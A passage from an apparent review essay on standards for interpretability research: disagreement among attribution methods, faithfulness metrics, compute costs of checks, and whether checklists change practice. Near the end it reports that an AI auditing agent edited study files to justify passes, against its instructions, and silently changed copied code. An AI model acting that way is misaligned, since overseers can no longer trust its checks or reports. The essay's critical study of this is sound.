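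On images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP) was 0.90, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size matters, because the first pair scored whole patches and the second scored single pixels. They may be right, but the two pairs also use different methods, so this comparison can't show whether feature size caused the difference.

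A separate study asked 25 researchers and engineers which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Readers have no better way to choose between two conflicting maps if a paper doesn't explain what each one measures.

### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement across methods as a practical sign of robustness and disagreement as a prompt to look more closely. This is sensible advice for an analyst deciding what to investigate, but agreement is much weaker as evidence in a paper, because methods can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

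Explanation methods can agree because they share settings, as in the earlier multiplication example. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports rank correlations above 0.91 between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on three datasets when both used the same rule for choosing the baseline. On one of those datasets, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 for the same kind of network. The paper rightly treats the high correlations as a sign of matching settings, not as an independent check.

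Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree on it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This may be useful for a company that wants consistent explanations, but the agreement then results from the training, so it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

In *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022) tested explanation methods on networks that identify tissues from gene activity. With most methods, repeated runs on the same network named different top genes. Averaging over many runs and several networks made each method far more reproducible and brought the results of different methods into closer agreement.

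But the two types of network in the study, both about 97% accurate, still had no top genes in common after averaging. For the more complex type, the averaged list didn't overlap with the lists from before averaging. Anyone who looked only at the agreement between methods would have been confident in either network's averaged list. The networks may use different genes, in which case both lists could be faithful, but then a biologist couldn't learn from either one which genes define a liver.

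The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which compared attributions for sparse autoencoder features with the measured effects of intervening on those features. In one part of the experiment, three methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects poorly. These methods would have scored higher than any pair in the genomics benchmark under a standard based only on agreement.

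Even the amount of agreement can be ambiguous. In a credit-risk model described in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, yet the feature LIME ranked first came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. An author could truthfully report either 80% agreement or disagreement about the most important feature. Nauta and colleagues seem right to classify agreement between methods under coherence, their term for plausibility, and separate from correctness.

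### The tests of faithfulness also disagree

Researchers can instead test each explanation for faithfulness, but they have many such tests, and these conflict too. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC, which applies 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity to 17 explanation methods on images, 3D scans and point clouds. For each method, they tested whether metrics for the same criterion ranked it more consistently than chance.

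On images, the metrics agreed on how to rank three methods, including KernelSHAP, in a large majority of cases. For four others, including DeepLIFT, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, and about 10% would pass the test for agreement by luck. Failing the test doesn't prove that the metrics rank at random, since there may be too few metrics for the test to detect agreement. But a developer of one of these four methods could probably find a metric that makes it look good.

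The complexity metrics agreed almost completely, but Klein and colleagues think the metrics were wrong. They treat every pixel separately, so they can rate a few scattered dots as simpler than one compact patch, even though most people would find the patch easier to understand. Explanation methods that share a baseline can also agree and still be wrong.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that three existing definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently. Sarpong and Commey's checklist asks for only one faithfulness measure, so authors should choose it before they see the scores and say why it fits their claim.

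### Which items the evidence supports

The case for making items compulsory is strongest for those that reveal selective reporting, such as G4, under which authors report results for the whole test set. Authors seldom mention failures, according to the survey, and the benchmark shows that a few good pictures can easily hide them.

The case for requiring three methods is weaker. A second method can show that a result depends on the choice of method, and 86% of genomics papers use only one. But if two of three methods agree, that doesn't show they are right. If a paper claims that its model uses a motif, masking the motif in every test sequence would be more informative than two extra heatmaps.

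## What the required evidence costs in compute

Testing a motif by masking it takes only three runs of the model per sequence, including the control, whereas an extra heatmap of that sequence can take thousands. The more informative check sometimes needs much less compute, so a team with limited compute should work out how much each check needs before dropping any.

Some items require only a written description, so any team can include them. Others require extra runs of the model, and the most compute-intensive require new training.

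| Item | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| Baseline, seeds, rule for selecting examples, identification assumptions | None |
| Comparison with random scores | Almost none |
| Bootstrap over inputs | Minutes, if the team saved the scores for each input |
| Deletion test | One run of the model per masking step |
| Second method, second baseline or new sampling seed | Another set of explanations |
| Null comparison on random weights or shuffled inputs | Another set of explanations |
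| Second trained model or sparse autoencoder, or a model trained on shuffled labels | A training run and another set of explanations |

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements. Suppose a team explains a model's prediction for one DNA sequence of 1,000 letters. In silico mutagenesis replaces each letter with its three alternatives, which takes 3,000 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). LIME with 1,000 altered copies of the sequence takes 1,000 forward passes. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes, which compute the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 150 forward passes.

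| Method | One sequence | 4,000 sequences | 400 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| In silico mutagenesis | 3,000 | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| LIME | 1,000 | 4 million | 400,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 150 | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| All three | 4,150 | 16.6 million | 1.66 million |

Running all three methods on 4,000 sequences would take under five hours with a small model that processes 1,000 sequences a second, and 19 days with a large model that processes 10 a second. Zhou and colleagues, whose test sets had between 486 and 4,720 sequences, class this work as low effort. That is fair for the small model, but few people would say the same of a 19-day run.

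The deletion test, which they class as moderate effort, takes far less compute once the heatmaps exist. Masking the letters in 20 steps, for three methods and one random order, takes 80 passes per sequence, about 2% of the compute needed for the heatmaps. A null comparison on random weights doubles the compute because the team has to make every heatmap again.

Mutagenesis accounts for almost three quarters of the total. A team could replace it with a gradient estimate, which covers all 3,000 mutations in one forward and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as one letter turns into another, so it can miss an important letter where the model's output has levelled off.

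### Explaining a random sample of the test set

The simplest way to reduce compute is to explain a random sample of 400 sequences instead of all 4,000. This cuts it tenfold, so the large model would need about two days instead of 19.

The team loses some precision. If each explanation gets a score between 0 and 1, such as its overlap with a known motif, the standard deviation of the scores can't exceed 0.5. The 95% margin of error on the mean is therefore at most

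1.96 × 0.5 / √n = 0.98 / √n

which is about ±0.015 for 4,000 sequences and ±0.049 for 400. If the mean overlap is 0.45, compared with 0.10 for random scores, the wider margin doesn't affect the conclusion. It would matter if the team wanted to show that one method beats another by 0.02.

Zhou and colleagues want results for all test samples, mainly to prevent cherry-picking. A random subset prevents it equally well if the team draws it before seeing any scores and then publishes the list. Estimates for small groups are less precise, though. If a tenth of the sequences are enhancers, the subset contains about 40 of them, and the margin of error for that group is about ±0.15. A team that wants to make claims about enhancers should draw more of them.

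The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, examined a test set of 24 microscope slides on which software has to find faults such as blur and pen marks. The slides contain a huge number of pixels, but pixels from one slide are not independent, and four slides held 70% of the annotated area. To measure the effect, they used the Kish effective sample size,

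n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each slide's annotated area. It came to 6.2. Overlapping stretches of DNA, or many scans from one patient, would cause the same problem.

Comparing methods on the same inputs recovers some of the lost precision. Moutselos and Maglogiannis note that the interval around a single score can be ten times as wide as the interval around the difference between two closely related models' scores, because hard slides lower both scores. A team with 400 sequences should therefore subtract the random-score result sequence by sequence rather than compare two separate averages.

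### Why more inputs do not replace more seeds

All these margins apply to one trained model. If the team trained the model again with a new seed, the mean score would change for a reason that has nothing to do with which sequences it sampled. When each trained model gets its own random inputs, the standard error of the overall mean is

√(σ_m²/M + σ_x²/N)

where σ_m is the standard deviation between trained models, M the number of models, σ_x the standard deviation between inputs and N the total number of explanations. Suppose σ_m is 0.05 and σ_x is 0.3.

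| Trained models | Explanations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 400 (80 for each model) | 0.027 |

Using ten times as many inputs hardly reduces the error, because the first term does not change. Spreading the same 400 explanations over five models nearly halves the error, but requires four more training runs.

One extra training run can help show whether an improvement is larger than the noise between runs. Moutselos and Maglogiannis made an addition to their fault detector that raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, from 0.673 to 0.688. When they retrained the improved version with a new seed, it scored 0.692. Dividing the difference between these two runs of the improved version by 1.13 gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs, about 0.003. The improvement is about five times that.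 They note that an estimate from one pair of runs is very imprecise. They also seem to have retrained only the improved version, so if the original's score came from an unlucky run, both runs of the improved version would overstate the gain.

The same reasoning applies to the random seeds of an explanation method. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's top three features changed less often with 1,600 baseline rows than with 100, but the larger baseline requires the model to process roughly 16 times as many altered inputs. Five runs with 100 rows each need less than a third as much compute and show readers how unstable the ranking is. Explaining more borrowers with a single draw of 100 rows would not have revealed this instability.

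### What circuits cost

Exact activation patching is expensive for the same reason as mutagenesis, because it tests one change at a time. Méloux and colleagues put the cost at two forward passes per connection and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so 100 prompts take about 6.5 million passes, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. (A team that stores the unpatched result for each prompt should be able to save nearly half.)

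The ACDC algorithm patches connections one by one and removes those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching approximates the scores for all connections at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that, for a single prompt on GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about five hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and edge attribution patching took less than ten seconds. At those speeds, 100 repetitions would take about three weeks with ACDC and less than 17 minutes with edge attribution patching.

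The approximation loses some accuracy, though it is hard to say how much. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) tested both methods on three tasks that already had a published circuit. Edge attribution patching recovered the published circuit best on two, and a version of ACDC did best on the third. But published circuits can be incomplete, so a match with one is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that the approximation can miss interactions between components and produce less faithful circuits.

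The gradient approximation is also noisier than exact patching, so it needs more prompts. Estimating a connection's average effect to within 10% takes about (1.96r / 0.1)² prompts, where r is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the mean. On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured an r of about 0.5 for exact patching and often more than 1 for the approximation, which means about 96 prompts for the exact method and at least 384 for the approximation. Even so, the approximation needs only the equivalent of roughly 1,500 forward passes, while exact patching needs 6.2 million. However, extra prompts reduce only the noise, and they don't correct the error if the gradient misjudges a connection in the same direction on every prompt.

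A sensible compromise is to score every connection with the approximation and then patch the 200 highest-scoring ones exactly, which takes 40,000 passes with 100 prompts. Patching another 100 connections, drawn at random from the rejected ones, would take 20,000 more passes and show roughly how often the approximation misses an important connection. Together, the two steps take less than 1% of the compute needed to patch every connection exactly.

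*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a different remedy, a correction that accounts for curvature as well as slope. On Pythia-410M it raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, and researchers can limit it to the connections that look doubtful. Neither figure matters much in a full evaluation, where the slowest step was testing the circuit at ten sizes, which took 12 to 24 minutes whichever method had found it. Once a team uses an approximation, faster discovery saves little because the faithfulness test takes most of the remaining compute time.

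Approximations can still take a lot of compute. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) reports about one minute per circuit for 32 prompts on GPT-2 medium, with memory as the main obstacle on larger models. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that finding circuits made of learned features instead of whole components took about 24 hours for 2,000 prompts on one graphics card, even with gradient methods. One method took 48 hours when larger circuits were allowed. Repeating a one-day analysis 100 times, as Méloux and colleagues' recommendation seems to require, would take over three months on that card.

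A team can often avoid rerunning the method for each bootstrap sample. Edge attribution patching averages each connection's scores over the prompts, so a team that saves the scores for each prompt can compute the averages for any bootstrap sample from the saved scores. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, these are about 32 million numbers, or roughly 130 megabytes. The team can then select 100 circuits and compare them without running the model again. Measuring how well each circuit reproduces the model does need new runs, but the team could do that for ten of the 100. This shortcut doesn't work for ACDC, because whether it removes a connection depends on which ones it has already removed.

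Running times also depend on the software. The 2024 paper *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* introduced a program that ran the same ACDC algorithm much faster than the official implementation, at least on the paper's tiny two-layer model. A paper that reports its running time should therefore also name the code and hardware.

### What sparse autoencoders cost

The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder varies even more. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), researchers trained 30 autoencoders for each of three language models on two graphics cards. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about a day on one card for a single autoencoder, and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports much higher figures for two fairly small models. The comparison is rough because the cards differ.

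| Source | Language model | GPU-hours per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma-2-2B | 1.1 |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.5 |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma-2-9B | 4 |
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | Not specified | 24 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen3-1.7B | 116 |
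| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 |

The slowest autoencoder took about 300 times as long to train as the fastest, although its language model was smaller. Much of the gap probably comes from the amount of training text, which was about 500 million tokens for the fastest and 80 gigabytes for the slowest. If every paper had to train five autoencoders with different seeds, one team would need about 6 GPU-hours and another about 1,760.

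Training an autoencoder with a second seed can take less compute than the first run, because the language model's activations don't depend on the autoencoder's seed and a team can store them for reuse. *SPARC* (2025) reports about two hours of training on stored activations from ten image and text models, which is little compared with the work of extracting those activations. Storage then becomes the constraint, since activations take up far more space than the text they come from.

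Testing a finished autoencoder takes much less compute than training it. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, training took 24 hours and evaluation took 10 minutes. A team with enough compute for the training should therefore have enough for a few more tests.

### How authors report compute

Readers can judge whether a missing check would have taken too much compute only if they know how much the team used. NeurIPS rejects any submission that lacks its checklist, which includes an item on compute. For that item, authors report the hardware, memory and running time for each experiment, estimate the total compute, and say whether the whole project used more than the experiments in the paper.

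Exploratory compute matters most for explanations, because that is when a team chooses its baselines, seeds and examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a careful breakdown totaling 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200 cards, mostly for training and storing activations. It says this total excludes exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers. That is more candid than most papers, but readers still can't tell how many alternatives the researchers tried.

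An older proposal turns the number of attempts into a result. Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, wanted authors to report the performance they would expect from the best of n random attempts, for every n up to the number they made:

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

where V is the score of a single attempt and the sum runs over the scores v that the team observed. The calculation needs no further runs. In one of their comparisons, a simple classifier beat a neural network when each got fewer than 10 attempts, and the network won with more. In another, they needed about 18 days on a graphics card to match a published score whose authors hadn't reported their search. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, only 10% gave the number of attempts and 14% the running time.

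Nobody seems to have applied this formula to explanations, but it would suit them. Suppose a team tries five baselines, gets overlaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 with the known motif, and reports only the 0.8. The formula gives 0.40 for a single attempt, 0.50 for the best of two and 0.66 for the best of five. A reader would see that half of the 0.8 came from the search. The formula assumes random attempts, so it is only a rough guide when a researcher picks each baseline after seeing the last result.

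Two proposals from 2026 deal with the budget in advance. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) sets a reporting standard for software-engineering tools built on language models. Researchers report the number of runs, the minimum required, the stopping rule, the budget, the tokens used and, if available, the cost. They keep running the tool until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. In the test case, Ortin required at least 30 runs and a 95% interval no wider than 0.01. One model needed 30 runs, and the other, whose results varied more, needed 67. Each used about 2.6 million tokens, so the number of runs alone is a poor measure of compute.

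The same rule would work well for SHAP, because stable explanations would need only a few runs and unstable ones would get more. But the rule has some defects. The first model's interval was narrower than required at 30 runs, and about 20 would have been enough. Stopping as soon as an interval looks narrow can also make it too optimistic, and Ortin accepts that researchers should check for this. The interval also covers only repeated runs on the same 164 programming problems, so more runs can't show how a tool would do on new problems. Using more inputs to learn what a new seed would do fails for the same reason.

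Moutselos and Maglogiannis list the compute needed for each check. Resampling the test slides takes minutes of processor time, as does surveying 200 random ways to split the data. Changing an undocumented preprocessing step requires a new evaluation, and a second seed requires a training run. Retraining on a different split would take about 6 GPU-hours, so they do the survey first to see whether retraining is worthwhile. Their estimate for the preprocessing check may be too low, because they didn't run the full version themselves. Still, a standard for explanations should include a similar list, so that referees can see which omissions are hard to excuse.

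### An order of priority

The table below is an illustration and not part of any published standard. It uses the DNA example and the large model that processes 10 sequences a second. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Budget | Checks to add | Added computing |
|---|---|---|
| Small | All written items; Integrated Gradients on 400 random sequences with two baselines; comparison with random scores; one run on random weights; the motif-masking test | 5 hours |
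| Medium | One retrained model, explained in the same way; a deletion test with a random-order control; LIME on the same 400 sequences | 15 hours and one training run |
| Large | Three more retrained models; 19 more random networks, for a formal test; Integrated Gradients on all 4,000 sequences; mutagenesis on the 400 | 4 days and three training runs |

Excluding training, all three rows take under five days in total, compared with 19 for three methods on the full test set. The checks in the small budget come first because any one of them could overturn the claim. If the heatmaps look the same with random weights, or masking the motif changes nothing, the team can stop and save the rest of the money.

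Retraining comes before extra methods in the example because a claim about what cells do shouldn't depend on one training seed. A bank that has to explain refusals from the one credit model it uses should skip the retraining and use that budget for more baseline samples, since only that model affects its customers.

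## Fixed checklists or continuous review, and whether checklists change practice

A team may know that a run on random weights takes only a few hours and still skip it. Most proposals assume that the team would do the run if a conference required it. Medicine and biology have tested similar assumptions, and the results for unenforced checklists are fairly discouraging.

### What happens when a journal asks for a checklist

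The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a paper on animal experiments should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. The journal requested a completed ARRIVE checklist for one half and handled the other half as usual. It eventually accepted 332 papers from the checklist group and 340 from the other. None of these papers met every item. Only the description of how the animals were housed and kept clearly improved, from 52% of papers to 74%.

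It takes authors only a minute to add a sentence about cages or to admit that nobody was blinded, but the admission may put off a referee, while the sentence about cages doesn't make them look bad. If explanation papers are similar, a checklist would get authors to state their baselines more readily than to admit that they ran no null comparison.

Because the groups were assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that the request itself achieved little. But it tested only one long checklist at one journal, and a shorter one might work better. Hair and colleagues suggest stricter editorial policies or a focus on a few key items.

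The evidence on CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, is more favourable but weaker. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than others on 25 of 27 aspects of reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, so those that did may have had better editors or more careful authors. Endorsement can also mean either a line in the instructions or a compulsory form, or something in between.

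Enforcement seems to help. In 2013 the *Nature* journals introduced a compulsory checklist for the life sciences. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019), in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?*, compared papers in these journals from before and after the change with similar papers from other publishers. Among the *Nature* journals' papers on live animals, the share that covered randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions rose from zero to 16%, so most still fell short even with a compulsory checklist. The share hardly changed at the other publishers, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the rise.

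All three studies measured reporting, which can improve without the research itself improving. Under the *Nature* checklist, authors had to include a statement about randomisation even if they had not randomised. Admitting this makes a paper more honest but does not improve the experiment. Disclosure could plausibly improve research indirectly, because some authors may prefer to run a control rather than admit that they skipped it, but none of these studies can show that effect.

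### Checklists in machine learning

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the share of accepted papers that linked to code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. This rise can't all be attributed to the checklist, because the conference introduced a code policy at the same time, researchers were already sharing more code, and there was no comparison group. Only about a third of reviewers said that the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Demirezen, Taşkaya Temizel and Brouwer (2024), in *Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG*, note that the checklist's designers also thought reproducibility would require major cultural and organisational changes.

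Demirezen and colleagues cite Gundersen and Kjensmo's earlier audit of 400 papers from two AI conference series, which found that authors adequately documented only about 25% of the variables needed to reproduce a result.

In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 anonymous checklist responses from language-processing conferences. They found signs that authors reported more about hyperparameters and computing efficiency after the conferences introduced the checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers meet more of the checklist's items, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to answer "yes" when the accurate answer is "partly".

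*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment at NeurIPS that tried to check the answers automatically. Authors volunteered 234 papers for a language model to compare with the conference checklist. In a survey afterwards, 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. That figure probably overstates what a compulsory tool would achieve, because these were volunteers reporting their intentions. Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could raise the assistant's scores by inventing justifications.

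Schätz and Sugawara's case study applied checklists to a graph neural network paper in cell biology. The checklists didn't exist when the paper came out, so the study can't show whether they would have changed what the paper's authors did. Using the items on image data, Schätz and Sugawara found a lack of explicit pixel sizes and time stamps, which a reader needs to convert a cell's movement into micrometres per hour. Using the items on software, they found that there was no container file, which would have let others rebuild the original software environment. They discovered the most serious problem, the unverifiable output, only when they ran the code.

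### A dispute that disclosure would not have settled

Lan and colleagues doubt that a form completed once, at submission, suits a field whose findings change quickly. Their main example is a dispute about how small networks learn group operations.

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must predict the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other.

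In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that networks combine reorderings using representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their reorderings. They confirmed their account with ablations, which remove parts of a network to see what changes.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts reorderings into cosets, which here are sets such as "all reorderings that move the object in position 5 to position 1".

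In one of their examples, a neuron helps to decide whether two reorderings together move an object from position 5 to position 1. The first reordering moves the object to some position k, so the second must move whatever is in position k to position 1.

| Middle position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the first reordering moves the object to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
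| Added if the second reordering moves k to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the middle positions match. For example, if the first reordering moves the object to position 4 but the second fills position 1 from position 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and the answers for all of them identify the reordering.

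Both papers passed peer review and tested their explanations by experiment. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found a structure that both teams had missed. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov.) The matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, which for five objects can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrices and the cosets can therefore describe the same computation, because finding where a matrix sends the fifth vector is equivalent to finding where the reordering sends the fifth object.

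Wu and colleagues tested their explanation unusually strictly, by writing a program that uses it and the network's weights to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it higher than the network's true accuracy. The program was three times as fast as measuring accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of reorderings, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence for the new explanation, although most of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee, and Wu and colleagues call their work only a step towards unification.

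Lan and colleagues say that the first two papers were partially correct but incomparable because of their experimental methods. Wu and colleagues give a somewhat different account in the third paper, emphasising the overlooked structure and the lack of rigorous ways to evaluate an explanation. Fuller disclosure would probably not have settled the dispute, because Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the original set-up and published their code, but a more demanding test helped to settle it.

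The example also supports continuous review because the three papers appeared over 20 months, and a reader of the first cannot learn from it that the other two exist. Stander and colleagues write that it took extensive effort to understand why their interpretation differed from the earlier one. A shared page for the claim could have saved others that work.

### How continuous review would work

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform to complement peer review. Researchers would post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, a negative result or one extra ablation. Others could comment on a single plot or continue an unfinished experiment, and the platform would credit everyone who contributed.

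Guidelines would come out of these discussions. For instance, someone might propose that every circuit paper include a certain test because it exposed an error in one study. Another researcher could reply with a case in which the test gave the wrong answer. The page would keep both arguments and their evidence, and professional auditors could consult it when choosing their own standards.

The platform would also link each claim, such as "these heads perform the task", to the plots, metrics and assumptions behind it. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

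The best argument for this system is that important criticism often arrives after publication. A form completed when Wang and colleagues published the Mary and John circuit could not have mentioned Makelov and colleagues' later work on dormant paths, but a claim page could have linked to it within a day. Lan and colleagues give another example, a comment on the forum LessWrong in which a researcher reported that a stricter test of the same circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Someone who reads only the paper won't see that comment.

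A fixed form also can't anticipate every way a study can go wrong. Lan and colleagues imagine auditors examining a study that claims to have found the parts of a model that recognise heart attacks from short descriptions. The data, the altered prompts and a small replication all pass. Then the auditors notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Patching a component might raise that probability from 0.30 to 0.40 but also raise the probability of "routine" from 0.30 to 0.45, with both gains coming from other words. The component would then look important for the urgent label, even though patching it makes the model slightly prefer "routine". A checklist item asking the team to state its metric would not have prevented this, because the team did state it.

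The plan to score claims automatically is less convincing. Lan and colleagues suggest probabilistic soft logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The usual rule for combining two statements is

A and B = max(0, A + B − 1)

so a claim that needs three assumptions, each rated 0.9, gets 0.7. The result looks precise, but it depends entirely on who chose 0.9 and why. Lan and colleagues intend such scores only as suggestions for people to check. Many readers would probably look at the score and ignore the arguments.

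They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want any standard to be only one of several considerations. They also say that nobody should trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. That applies to their own platform, which depends on active users they have not yet recruited.

Recruiting reviewers may be the hardest part. Researchers are busy, and Lan and colleagues admit that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige. They hope public portfolios of reviews will count in a researcher's career, but they will only if employers value them. Unlike MIAME, the proposed platform has no journal mandates or permanent institution to support it. A conference could provide some of this support by giving every accepted interpretability paper a page for later replications and corrections.

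### Checking papers by running the code

Lan and colleagues also hope that AI agents will run the code behind published claims. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, MechEvalAgent, in *The Story is Not the Science*. They did so partly because submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025 and reviewers rarely have time to run code.

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It receives a study's plan, report, code, data and instructions, and answers yes-or-no questions in three groups. The coherence questions cover whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, the agent runs the code and tries to repeat the study without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares the results. For generalisability, it tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. MechEvalAgent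 is still a checklist, but it collects the answers by experiment instead of asking the authors.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of interpretability research. People wrote ten of them, and an AI research agent produced the other 20, ten by repeating published studies and ten by investigating open questions. MechEvalAgent assessed each piece three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time.

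Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. A study counted as failing if it failed a single item on a long list in any of the three runs, so these figures are less bad than they sound. Most of the studies were also machine-made, so the figures can't describe the published literature.

The individual findings are more informative. One AI-written report said that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning the circuit slightly favoured the wrong answer. Another gave a correlation of 0.66, but the replication got 0.72 because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. In a third, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments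 described in its paper. A reader could have spotted the first problem in the report, but the missing code and the 20-example limit were visible only in the repository.

Three of the paper's authors served as human judges and used the same questions. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others that the judges had missed. The judges took 2.2 hours per study on average, while the agent usually took under 30 minutes for the machine-made studies and about an hour for the human-written ones. In one case the agent corrected a judge who had criticised a study for switching to a larger model without explanation. The code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

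The agent and the judges agreed on more than 80% of the answers. This is encouraging, but two reviewers who each passed 80% of items at random would agree 68% of the time. Only one judge assessed each study, so nobody knows how often two judges would have agreed. The judges rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 extra problems are real, but independent experts did not confirm them.

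Bai and colleagues also tested one version of the agent that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average. Bai and colleagues conclude that running the code matters, which is probably right. But both restricted versions tended to mark too many items as failed. If a version fails every item it can't verify, it will disagree with the judges even when it has interpreted the study correctly.

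The agent also made mistakes that would be serious in a real audit. In early runs it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, which its instructions forbade. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files, but it still occasionally changed copied code without saying so. Its tests on new models could be superficial. It also missed 20 problems that the judges found. In one of these, a report presented a score from translation alone as an average over the whole task.

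Even a perfect version of such an agent could miss a misleading heatmap or patch, because a misleading result can be perfectly reproducible. A journal that used an agent like this should also have it run any missing null comparison, since it already has the code and the model.

### Whether standards are premature, restrictive or unnecessary

Many researchers would object that interpretability is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts show where people disagree, and that the field will be harder to organise once it is larger. These are good reasons to discuss standards, but not necessarily to impose them. The objection is convincing against a compulsory faithfulness metric, since the existing metrics often conflict and nobody knows which to prefer. It is much weaker against disclosure requirements, because readers will still need to know the baseline used for Integrated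 Gradients, whatever researchers come to think of the method.

A related worry is that methods change too quickly for a fixed checklist. Lan and colleagues answer that broad approaches such as activation patching last, much as good programming habits outlive particular tools. They may be too optimistic about some methods, but a checklist can survive a mistake in one item. MIAME has survived even though its requirement for scanned images seems to have lapsed.

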